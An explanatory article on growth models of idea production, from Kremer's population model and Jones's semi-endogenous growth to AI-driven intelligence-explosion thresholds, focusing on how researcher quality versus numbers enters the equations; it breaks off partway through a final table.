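# Better Researchers or More Researchers: Quality and Numbers in Growth Models of Idea Production

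## How growth models turn researchers into ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over long periods. In most of its modern models, the rise comes from technology, broadly defined to include crop varieties and accounting methods as well as machines, and technology comes from people who spend their time looking for new ideas. The models are small, with one equation for the speed at which ideas arrive and another for the number of people looking for them. Economists built them to explain the steady growth of rich countries in the twentieth century and the long acceleration before it. In the past decade, they and others have applied the same equations to AI systems that do research. Growth stays steady for some parameter values and keeps speeding up for others, depending largely on how the number of researchers changes over time.

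### Ideas and loaves

Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A bread recipe is nonrival because every bakery in the world can use it at once, while a loaf is gone once a household eats it. Kremer (1993) applied this idea to population in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. A larger population has more potential inventors, and their inventions don't have to be divided among more people, since inventing a technology costs the same however many people use it.

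Nonrivalry is also the source of increasing returns. A town that doubles its bakers, ovens and flour gets twice the bread. If the extra bakers also improve the recipe, the town gets more than twice the bread, because the better recipe works in the old ovens as well as the new ones.

### The idea production function

The equation for the arrival of ideas, the idea production function, has this form in most of the literature:

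dA/dt = δ × N^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of knowledge or technology. For a bakery, it could be the number of loaves produced with a fixed staff, ovens and supply of flour, and dA/dt is then the number of loaves that new methods add each year. N is the number of researchers, here the bakers who spend their days testing methods. The constant δ (delta) is how much one baker's testing yields, before adjusting for crowding or for what the trade already knows.

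The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. Two bakers working at the same time may both test the same yeast, and sharing their findings takes time. If λ is 1, none of this effort is wasted, and doubling N doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling N raises the rate by only 41%. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the usual nickname for this penalty, the "stepping-on-toes effect".

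β (beta) measures the rising difficulty of ideas. A bakery's first improvements are cheap ones, such as a thermometer, and later ones take longer. Dividing the equation by A makes the effect easier to see:

growth rate of A = δ × N^λ × A^(−β)

If N stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When β = 0, past discoveries don't affect the growth rate. When β = 1, the same testers add the same number of loaves every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. When β is above 1, the number of loaves they add falls each year. Notation varies between papers. Many write φ (phi) for 1 − β, while Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write φ for β itself and use β for the exponent on capital.

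### Steady growth, with and without more researchers

Paul Romer's 1990 model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate of technology is δN. A fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

The second of those implications fits the twentieth century badly. As Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out, technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, while the number of researchers has grown greatly. Charles Jones proposed the standard repair in 1995, which is to let β be positive. The growth rate can then hold steady only if N^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. If n is the growth rate of researcher numbers and g the growth rate of A, the condition is λn = βg, so that

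g = λ × n / β

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research drives it, but it lasts only while research input keeps growing. With a constant N, technology still improves, but ever more slowly in percentage terms. The formula contains no δ, so if every researcher permanently became twice as productive, technology would grow faster for a while and remain at a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its growth rate would eventually return to λn/β. Kremer also notes that in Jones's case the eventual growth rate does not depend on research productivity per head.

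### Kremer's loop

In both of these models N comes from outside. Kremer let technology determine it, and four steps lead from that change to explosive growth.

In a simple farming economy, output depends on technology (A), population (N) and land. Inventors are a constant share of the population, and the amount of land is fixed at 1. Output is A × N^α, where α (alpha) is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A × N^(α − 1), which falls as the population grows if technology stays the same.

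The model then adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income is above some subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Only one population size keeps income at that level, and it is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Better technology (a higher A) therefore eventually raises population but not income per person.

Kremer modeled research using Romer's case, in which technology grows at the rate δN. He reasoned that each person has the same chance of being "lucky or smart enough" to invent something, whatever the size of the population.

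The last step joins the two halves. By the Malthusian condition population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of N = δ × N / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the level, which makes growth hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, instead of equally long as under exponential growth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working with such equations expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something outside the model has to take over before the date at which the formula reaches infinity, but the formula may still describe a long stretch of the path up to that point.

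Kremer then compared the prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. The estimated population was 125,000 in 1,000,000 BC, growing by about 0.0003% a year. It was 170 million in the year 1, growing by 0.056% a year; 900 million in 1800, growing by 0.58%; and three billion in 1960, growing by 2%. Across 37 periods, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. Weighting the periods by length barely changed the slope, but the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 62%.

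How much this proves is debatable. The figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology, and Erdil and Besiroglu grant that there is reasonable disagreement about how reliable data from the distant past are and how closely such models fit them. Dropping those early figures barely changed Kremer's slope, which makes their reliability less of a concern.

A second test, which hardly uses the time series, also supports the model. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, the ranking of these regions by technology exactly matched their ranking by land area, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 120. However, five regions make a very small sample, and the simple model fits one of them poorly. When calibrated to the Old World,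 it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, against an estimate of 0.36.

### Why the loop broke

In 1960 three electrical engineers fitted a similar curve to population data and extended it forward. They announced, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In Kremer's figures, population growth instead peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed.

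Kremer's own model includes an explanation for why the curve failed. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, but real families take time to grow and can only grow so fast. As technology improves faster, population eventually falls behind and income per person starts to rise. Rising income increases the number of surviving children when incomes are low but reduces it when they are high, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. After this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, better technology no longer produces more people. Growth then follows Jones's formula and depends on how fast a society can keep increasing its number of researchers.

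### Researchers that can be copied

Software that does a researcher's work would close the loop again. Nobody has to raise and train a second copy; it needs only a computer to run on. Ord sets out a simple version, following earlier work by Davidson and colleagues. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of computing hardware. The number of AI researchers is then N = C × A, since halving the computation that each one needs doubles the number that the same machines can run. Putting this into the idea production function gives

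growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Suppose C stays fixed. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and AI progress accelerates through better software alone, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows.

The literature usually expresses this condition as a ratio called the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The explosion threshold is r = 1. At r = 2, one doubling of research input doubles technology twice, which then doubles research input twice more for the next round. At r = 0.5, each round produces half as many doublings as the last.

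That threshold assumes that research input rises in proportion to technology, though it need not. In Kremer's farming economy, a 1% improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − α) per cent more people, where 1 − α is land's share. Kremer's generous estimate of that share is one third, so a 1% improvement supports 3% more people, and any r above one third is enough for acceleration.

Papers define r in different ways. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the combined equation for dA/dt, 1 + λ − β, whereas most of the AI research literature uses it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but they usually have different values when λ and β differ. With λ = 1, for example, β = 0.2 gives a ratio of 5 and an exponent of 1.8, while β = 3.1 gives a ratio of 0.32 and an exponent of −1.1.

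Ord also argues that passing a threshold of this kind is not enough for truly hyperbolic growth. The time from one AI system to its successor must also shrink towards zero. If that time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential for a period, but it will not approach infinity at a finite date.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their method uses the idea production function with λ set to 1. Growth per researcher is then δ × A^(−β), so β is the percentage by which growth per researcher falls when A rises by 1%. For the United States as a whole, they measured A as total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual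 property by the wages of highly skilled workers.

For 1930 to 2015 this gives a β of about 3.1. Each time productivity doubles, keeping up the same growth rate therefore takes 8.6 times as many researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the same β, along with one of about 2.4 if λ is three quarters, and puts the growth of research effort at 4.3% a year. By Jones's formula, long-run productivity growth is then 4.3/3.1, or about 1.4% a year.

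The *Online Appendix* (2019) recomputes everything with other wage measures and gets a β of 2.5 or 2.6 for the whole economy. β varies far more between fields than between wage measures. All the figures below assume λ = 1. The first row is the published baseline, and the rest come from the two recalculations.

| Field | β | r = 1/β | Researchers needed to keep up the pace after one doubling of A |
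|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, baseline | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times as many |
| Whole US economy, other wage measures | 2.5 to 2.6 | about 0.4 | about 6 times |
| US agriculture | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 0.65 | about 3 times |
| Corn yields, two measures of research | 3.7 to 6.4 | 0.16 to 0.27 | 13 to 84 times |
| Computer chip density (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times |

The chip figure is consistent with the paper's most quoted finding, that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about twenty times in between, so the number of researchers needed rose by only about 15% with each doubling. One of the two measures for cotton has a negative β, meaning that research on it became more productive, but this is a rare exception. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable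 consensus that constant research effort does not produce constant proportional progress.

These data determine the ratio λ/β much more precisely than either parameter. Trammell and Korinek stress that the estimates are consistent with both parameters being high or both being very low, and that the figure for chips assumes the industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. The definition of research input matters just as much. Kremer, using population as the input and 1% a year as its growth rate, estimated λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which makes r equal to 2. Most of the gap between 2 and 0.32 comes from the growth rate in the denominator, because research effort grew about four times as fast as population.

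If the economy-wide ratio, r, of one third also held for automated research, copying researchers would not cause explosive growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which machines take over research, the number of machines grows with output, and people still do the rest of the work. Long-run growth in technology then rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They see reasons why r might be higher for AI research than the economy-wide average, including estimates above 1 for AI software.

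The threshold also drops if machines take over ordinary production. Output then builds more machines, which produce more output, and research input can rise faster than technology. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth turns hyperbolic once r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1, so if r is 0.32, any capital exponent above 0.68 is enough. Tasks that resist automation could still limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several models in which such bottlenecks keep growth bounded, and contrasts them with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity remains possible if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

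In all of these models, the input that grows is the number of people, or of machines that stand in for them, and the constant δ includes what each one contributes. Kremer also let research productivity rise with income, but this made no difference over the long run, because population growth in a Malthusian world keeps income constant, and with it productivity per head. Ord similarly observes that when the AI version treats better software only as more copies, it describes a "labour explosion", and that an intelligence explosion still lacks a model.

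## Where researcher quality can enter the equation

In the idea production function, N counts researchers, but their quality is part of the constant δ. Comparing quality with numbers requires a separate symbol, q, for how much one researcher contributes to the rate of discovery when the number of researchers, their tools and existing knowledge stay the same.

Researcher quality, q, can enter the equation in four ways. It can multiply N, have its own exponent, raise δ once, or change λ or β. Many papers use one of these without comment, but the choice determines how many ordinary researchers it takes to replace an outstanding one, and whether better researchers can raise growth permanently.

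### Quality as extra headcount

The simplest choice multiplies numbers by quality before applying the parallelization penalty:

growth rate of A = δ × (qN)^λ × A^(−β)

Ten bakers of quality 2 now discover as much as twenty of quality 1, so whatever holds for N in growth models also holds for qN, the "effective" number of researchers. The penalty applies to quality as well as number. If λ is 0.75, doubling either one raises the rate of discovery by 68%.

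Bloom and colleagues count researchers this way, dividing research spending by the wage of college graduates, so a researcher who earns half as much as another counts for half as much. If laboratories hire the best people first and later recruits are weaker, the recruits' lower pay reduces their weight in the count. Bloom and colleagues give this as their main reason for setting λ to 1, because their count already adjusts for the dwindling supply of talent, one possible cause of a lower λ.

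However, wages measure quality only relative to other people. If every graduate became twice as productive and all wages doubled, research spending and the graduate wage would rise together and the effective number of researchers would stay the same. The improvement would show up in δ instead. Bloom and colleagues also point out that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. The graduate wage would then rise too slowly, and dividing research spending by it would overstate the effective number of researchers. They repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

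### An exponent of its own

Two bakers may test the same yeast without knowing it, but one baker who is twice as good has no reason to test it twice. Quality might therefore escape some or all of the penalty on numbers. Giving it a separate exponent allows for this:

growth rate of A = δ × q^κ × N^λ × A^(−β)

κ (kappa) is the quality exponent. Doubling quality multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^κ, and doubling numbers multiplies it by 2^λ. If κ equals λ, quality is extra headcount again. If κ is larger, a given percentage improvement in quality does more than the same percentage increase in numbers.

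One natural benchmark is κ = 1, where researchers who are twice as good discover twice as much, however many of them there are. With λ at 0.75, doubling discoveries through numbers alone would take 2.5 times as many researchers. A researcher who is Q times as good as an ordinary one is worth Q^(κ/λ) ordinary ones. Someone ten times as good would be worth ten ordinary researchers if κ equals λ, and about 22 if κ is 1 and λ is 0.75.

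Doubling the number of researchers can speed up discovery more than doubling their quality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a λ of 1.40 for AI software, which means that extra researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way. Doubling their number then multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, while doubling their quality with κ at 1 multiplies it by 2.

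The value of κ also depends on how one measures q. Since q^κ × N^λ equals (q^(κ/λ) × N)^λ, rescaling quality to q^(κ/λ) makes it a multiplier on headcount. κ is therefore meaningful only when q comes from an independent measure, such as wages, years of schooling or test scores.

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) raised each researcher's human capital (the skill that schooling builds) to a power, multiplied the result by the number of researchers, and raised the total to the power λ. If the power on human capital is 1, a researcher with twice the human capital counts as two researchers, and if it is 2, as four. κ is λ times the power on human capital.

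In his empirical analysis, Jones set the power to zero, which makes κ zero and treats researchers as equally good in every rich country and every decade from 1950 to 1993. He reasoned that nobody is hired as a researcher without a certain level of education, so more schooling in the general population need not make researchers better. This is plausible for the minimum requirement, but it would fail if laboratories became more selective as the pool of graduates grew, or if researchers trained for longer.

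Davidson and Houlden (2025) give an example with κ above λ in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their simple model of research, λ is 0.6, and cognitive labour has a further exponent of one half because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. They apply λ to the number of systems but not to their speed. Having 30 times as many systems therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15.

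Speed is only one part of quality, but the example shows how much the result depends on where quality enters the equation. If the penalty applied to both speed and numbers, the total would be 2.8 × 2.8, or about 8. In their main simulation, Davidson and Houlden instead convert gains in speed and capability into the number of parallel copies that would be equally useful. To match the earlier calculation, a doubling of speed would have to count as 3.2 times as many copies.

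### One-off improvements

Suppose the whole profession improves once and then stays at its new level, perhaps because universities find a better way to train scientists. The simplest way to model this is to raise δ. Doubling δ has the same effect as doubling q once when κ = 1.

As Jones's formula implies, the boost to growth is temporary. To see how it fades, one can work out how fast the growth rate itself changes. In a product like the one above, each factor contributes its own growth rate multiplied by its exponent. Writing g for the growth rate of technology, n for that of researcher numbers and g_q for that of quality,

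percentage change in g per year = λ × n + κ × g_q − β × g

A one-off improvement in researcher quality raises g, but g_q is zero before and after it. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, which makes the last term larger than the first, and g falls until the two terms balance again.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75, a β of 2.4 and research effort growing by 4.3% a year. In an example with these parameters, technology starts at its long-run growth rate of 0.75 × 4.3 / 2.4, or 1.34% a year. Then either q or N doubles overnight, and N continues to grow by 4.3% a year.

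| Years after the doubling | Growth if N doubles, or q doubles with κ = 0.75 | Technology compared with no doubling | Growth if q doubles with κ = 1 | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26% | 1.00 | 2.69% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.90% | 1.07 | 2.11% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.71% | 1.12 | 1.82% | 1.18 |
| 50 | 1.46% | 1.20 | 1.49% | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.37% | 1.23 | 1.37% | 1.32 |
| Long run | 1.34% | 1.24 | 1.34% | 1.33 |

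Half of the extra growth disappears within 13 to 15 years, but the technology it produced remains. For growth to return to its old rate, A^β must end up 2^κ times as high as it would otherwise have been, so A ends up 2^(κ/β) times as high. This factor is 1.24 if κ is 0.75 and 1.33 if κ is 1.

Doubling the number of researchers puts technology permanently about 16 years ahead, the time their number would have taken to double anyway. Doubling their quality, with κ at 1, puts it about 21 years ahead. With β this high, even researchers ten times as good, with κ at 1, would eventually leave technology only 2.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

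A one-off improvement in researcher quality doesn't change the explosion threshold either. When AI systems do the research and N rises with the efficiency of their software, the growth rate of A is proportional to q^κ × A^(λ − β). A higher q multiplies this growth rate but leaves the exponent on A unchanged. If λ is below β, the growth rate jumps and then slows as before. If λ is above β, growth accelerates with or without the improvement, and doubling q when κ is 1 halves the time until A becomes infinite in the formula.

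### Quality that keeps rising

If quality improves every year, its contribution no longer fades. Growth is steady when the growth rate stops changing, which requires

β × g = λ × n + κ × g_q

With β at 2.4 and κ at 1, quality that rises by 1% a year adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth in technology. In principle, rising quality could replace growth in the number of researchers. To keep technology growing by 1.34% a year with a fixed number of researchers, quality would have to rise by 3.2% a year, doubling every 21 or 22 years. If κ were 0.75, quality would have to rise by 4.3% a year, as fast as the number of researchers does now.

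Longer education cannot raise researcher quality forever. Jones notes that a person can spend at most a whole lifetime acquiring skills. Once quality levels off, g_q is zero and κ drops out of the formula, however large it is. Long-run growth is then λn/β again. The share of the workforce doing research also has a limit, so in Jones's model the number of researchers ultimately grows no faster than the population.

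These limits might not matter for a long time, and growth would then fall slowly. Jones calculated what would happen if the share of workers doing research stopped rising while the population of the leading economies grew by 1% a year. Productivity growth starts at 1.46% a year, its average from 1950 to 1993. With λ at 0.5 and β at 2.5, it eventually falls to 0.2%, and half of that fall takes about 26 years. With other plausible parameter values, half of the fall takes anywhere from 3 to 82 years. The same equation applies if quality stops rising.

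Quality and numbers may have different limits in machines than in people. A person's education has to fit into a lifetime, but software has no such constraint, and its quality may rise with technology. In that case, q adds to the exponent on A and can change the threshold.

### Quality that changes an exponent

Better researchers could also change the exponents λ and β. Bakers who keep careful notes and read each other's might rarely repeat a test, which would raise λ. Bakers who understand the chemistry of dough might find improvements that nobody could reach by trial and error, which could lower β. A lasting change in either exponent permanently affects growth, unlike a one-off rise in δ.

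If better coordination raises λ from 0.75 to 0.85 in the worked example, long-run growth rises permanently from 1.34% to 1.52% a year. The immediate effect depends on the number of researchers. With a million researchers, the rate of discovery becomes about four times as high, because a million to the power of 0.1 is about 4, while with a single researcher it doesn't change.

Better coordination alone could not make growth in this economy explosive. Even if researchers never duplicated any work, λ would be 1 and the returns to research, r, would be 1/2.4, or 0.42, well short of the threshold of 1. AI software may be much closer to the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2 with the exponent of one half on cognitive labour. With the other values unchanged, r would be 1 if λ were 0.5, and 2 if λ were 1.

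Lowering β is more powerful, because β is in the denominator. Cutting it from 2.4 to 1.2 would double long-run growth, and cutting it below 0.75 would take the economy past the threshold, provided research input rises in proportion to technology. But being able to reach new ideas doesn't necessarily lower β. The chemist bakers may open up a fresh supply of improvements, as easy to find as those the trade was finding when A was half as large. In the worked example, growth would become 5.3 times as fast and then fade, because the new supply would run down as the old one did. Technology would end up twice as advanced as otherwise, but β would be unchanged. For β to fall, better researchers would have to slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and go on doing so as knowledge accumulates.

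*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) shows how a change in an exponent can permanently raise growth. It adds capital, such as computers and laboratory equipment, to the idea production function. When capital becomes more important in research, growth speeds up because ideas raise output, higher output pays for more capital, and the extra capital produces more ideas. With the paper's values of 0.4 for λ and 0.5 for β, and capital growing as fast as output, technology grows 1.25 times as fast as the population if capital accounts for a fifth of research costs, and twice as fast if it accounts for a third.

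This effect comes from an input that can keep accumulating, so it doesn't automatically apply to researcher quality. It does show why quality's place in the equation matters more than the size of the improvement, because a change in an exponent can alter growth permanently, even when it looks small compared with a doubling of q.

### Many weak researchers for one strong one

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how the standard equation adds researchers together. The equation measures research in units of efficiency, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

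A separate exponent for quality doesn't remove this difficulty. A κ above λ raises the number of students needed, for instance from 10 to 22, but some number is always enough. Raising δ has the same limitation. If better researchers face a lower β, the number of weaker ones needed to match them grows as technology advances. With λ at 0.75 and β at 1.2 for the strong researchers and 2.4 for the weak ones, that number triples each time technology doubles, but it is still finite at any given moment. Ruling out replacement altogether requires a different kind of model, in which weaker researchers cannot do some of the tasks at all.

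How much this matters for the AI models depends on what their measure of software progress includes. If better software only reduces the computation needed to run the same AI system, the company can run more copies of it, and multiplying N is exactly right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* begins with this case, treating all software improvements as reductions in the computation that a system of a given capability needs. Its research input is "effective R&D labor". With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before.

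*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is unusually explicit about the difference between having more AI systems and having more intelligent ones. If the quality of algorithms grows explosively, so does the number of AI systems that a company can run. To conclude that the systems become explosively more intelligent too, the paper must also assume that intelligence rises without limit with effective training compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

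*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves open how researcher quality enters the equation. It defines research input as "some measure of inputs to R&D" and technology as a measure of "efficiency or ideas". It then lets research input grow in proportion to technology, which gives the usual threshold of r = 1. This proportionality needs no further argument for efficiency gains, but for ideas that make each system more capable, it assumes that doubling technology is worth exactly as much as doubling headcount.

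That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If κ is larger than λ, counting better researchers as extra headcount understates what they add. But if weaker researchers can't make some discoveries at all, the same equation overstates what a company gains by running more copies of a system that can't make them.

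## When better technology makes better researchers: the effect on the explosion threshold

A single improvement in researcher quality cannot make growth explosive, but quality may go on rising because technology does. A bakery that sells more bread can send its testers on courses, and they come back better at their work. For AI the link is more direct, since the researchers are themselves products of the technology. The simplest model makes quality a power of technology:

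q = A^θ

θ (theta), the quality feedback, is the percentage by which researcher quality rises when technology rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, researchers become 41% better each time technology doubles. If θ is 1, they become twice as good. Putting this into the equation with a separate exponent for quality gives

growth rate of A = δ × N^λ × A^(κθ − β)

q has dropped out, and its whole effect is now in the exponent on A. An economy with a β of 2.4 and a κθ of 0.4 grows exactly like one with a β of 2 whose researchers never improve. Long-run growth becomes λn/(β − κθ). With λ at 0.75 and research effort growing by 4.3% a year, that is 1.61% a year instead of 1.34%, and the gain doesn't fade. If κθ exceeds β, no steady growth rate exists, and technology accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers.

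β and κθ always appear together, so data on technology and headcount cannot separate them. This affects how to read the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. Since their count of researchers misses any improvement that all graduates share, the 3.1 is what remained after whatever help technology gave researchers between 1930 and 2015. An explosion would need feedback on top of it.

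### The combined condition

Researcher numbers can respond to technology as well. Let N = A^η, where η (eta) is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when technology rises by 1%. Then

growth rate of A = δ × A^(κθ + λη − β)

and growth is explosive when

κθ + λη > β

The left side adds up what a 1% improvement in technology contributes to later research, through better researchers and through more of them. The right side is how much harder that improvement makes the next one.

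Kremer's farming economy is a special case. Its researchers never improve, so θ = 0, and his simple research equation has λ = 1 and β = 0. Population N is proportional to A^η, where η = 1/(1 − α), or 3 if land's share of output is one third. The condition for an explosion is then 3 > 0. The growth rate and N are both proportional to A³, so the growth rate is proportional to population, as in his model. His later estimates, λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, give 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 again. He chose them partly to reproduce that historical pattern.

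For AI software on fixed hardware, η is 1, and if θ is 0, the condition is the usual λ > β. If raising researcher quality has the same effect as adding researchers, κ equals λ and the condition becomes r × (θ + η) > 1. With the economy-wide r of 0.32 and η at 1, θ would have to exceed about 2.1 to meet this condition.

### Kremer's two variants

Kremer considered letting research productivity rise with living standards because some poor and populous countries, such as India and China, were producing little research. He made each person's productivity proportional to income raised to some power, here called ε. A larger population then contains more potential inventors, but each is poorer and therefore less productive.

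Suppose a war or a plague changes the population while technology stays the same. If land's share is one third, extra people still speed up discovery unless ε is above 3, meaning that a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. If capital also contributes to output, with shares of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income for extra people to slow discovery.

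Over centuries the population follows technology, and the income effect vanishes. Income is A × N^(α − 1), so this version of the model has

θ = ε × (1 − (1 − α) × η)

In a Malthusian world, (1 − α) × η equals 1, so θ is 0 however large ε is. After the demographic transition, better technology no longer produces more people, so η is 0 and the same formula makes θ equal to ε. Technology then feeds back into idea production through the quality of researchers instead of their number.

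Kremer's other variant lets us use the twentieth century to test whether that second loop was strong enough to make growth explosive. In this variant, research productivity depends directly on the level of technology. In the extreme case, λ is 0, so the number of people doesn't affect the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to A³. Population's growth rate would still have been proportional to its size for most of history, because population would have followed technology. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, which in this model would have multiplied its growth rate by eight.

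Kremer used the same reasoning to reject any version of the model in which technology accelerates even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. In such a model, it would have risen by even more over the twentieth, to above 3.5%, but it clearly did not. In the notation used here, κθ was therefore no larger than β. Kremer doubted that the feedback was once strong and later weakened, since systematic science has if anything made one discovery more likely to lead to another. He also reports David Romer's observation that strong feedback from technology could explain why the Americas had more people in 1500 than the simple model predicts, although that version still fails for the modern period.

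The test covers human researchers, whose quality depends on schools, health and a limited working life. AI systems could have a much larger θ.

### How large the feedback must be

For growth to explode with a fixed number of researchers, a β of 3.1 and κ at 1, every 1% improvement in technology must raise researcher quality by more than 3.1%. A doubling of technology then has to make researchers at least 8.6 times as good, and two doublings 74 times as good. If the number of researchers also rises in proportion to technology, with λ at 1, the required increase in quality falls to 2.1% for each 1% improvement in technology, which makes researchers 4.3 times as good per doubling.

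The threshold looks far easier to reach in chip hardware, where β is about 0.2. A 1% increase in chip density needs to make chip researchers only 0.2% better, and a doubling needs to make them 15% better. Even so, the industry kept up its pace mainly by hiring. Without the eighteenfold increase in researchers since the early 1970s, keeping that pace would have required researchers 18 times as good.

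Some of the difference between 0.2 and 3.1 comes from the units. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period Bloom and colleagues measured, while economy-wide productivity takes decades to double once. A 1% rise in density is a much smaller achievement than a 1% rise in productivity, so it probably helps researchers less. θ would then be low in chips for the same reason that β is. Only the comparison between θ and β matters. As Tadepalli notes, technology has no natural units, so data can identify such feedback only relative to β.

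Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, contains one of the few attempts to add a quality term for chips. It starts from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research and attributes 60% of that, about 3, to human thinking. Better chips would let a company train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them. The note estimates that this extra capability might roughly double r, to about 6, then lowers the figure to 4 because the easier improvements are running out. In the combined condition, an increase from 3 to 6 means that κθ is about as large as λη. The doubling is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement of researcher quality, but the conclusion that chip progress could accelerate doesn't depend on it, because r is already 3 without it.

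### Quality that takes effort to build

Writing q = A^θ assumes that researchers improve the moment technology does. In practice someone has to improve them. Human capital is a stock of this kind, because new researchers need years of teaching, and AI developers have to design and train each new system. Quality can therefore have its own production equation, alongside the one for technology. With the numbers of people working on each held fixed,

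growth rate of A = δ × q^κ × A^(−β)

growth rate of q = δ_q × A^s × q^(−β_q)

The exponent s is the spillover from technology to the building of quality, such as better textbooks or faster computers for training. β_q measures how much harder it becomes to improve researchers who are already good. Growth is explosive if

κ × s > β × β_q

A 1% rise in technology makes researcher quality easier to improve. Quality then rises by s/β_q per cent, at which point the growing difficulty of improving it cancels the help from technology. That improvement supports a further rise in technology κ/β times as large. This second rise in technology is larger than the first if the product of the two spillovers, sκ, exceeds the product of the two kinds of diminishing returns, ββ_q.

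This is the two-technology case of a result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models an economy with many research sectors that make one another more productive. For instance, software can improve chip research, and better chips can improve software research. In the model, higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic feedback loop to the technological one. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no sector could produce explosive growth alone. In a simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

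Suppose that κ and s are both 1, β and β_q are both 0.5, and technology and quality each start by growing 1% a year. Growth in either can accelerate only if the other keeps improving. If quality immediately stopped improving, technology would take 83 years to double and another 117 years to double again. If both keep improving, the first three doublings take 59, 41 and 29 years.

The ratio s/β_q plays the role of θ because it is the percentage rise in quality that a 1% rise in technology eventually produces. Substituting it for θ in κθ > β gives the two-technology condition again, so improving researchers slowly delays an explosion but doesn't change the threshold. The ratio also shows why diminishing returns in training researchers matter as much as diminishing returns in research. If β is 3.1 and both κ and β_q are 1, s would have to exceed 3.1 for an explosion. If improving researchers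 were as hard as improving the economy's productivity, so that β_q was also 3.1, s would have to exceed 9.6.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition for AI companies that learn from each other. The group can exceed the threshold even if every company falls short on its own, because an advance at one company makes research at the others more productive and part of the benefit returns to the first company.

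### When quality has a ceiling

A constant θ implies that researchers can improve forever. The following example instead limits them to ten times their starting quality. The number of researchers is fixed, κ and θ are 1, β is 0.5, and technology starts by growing 2% a year. Without the limit, the formula would give infinite technology in year 100.

| Technology (start = 1) | Year reached, quality rises up to tenfold | Growth rate then | Year reached, quality never rises | Growth rate then |
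|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
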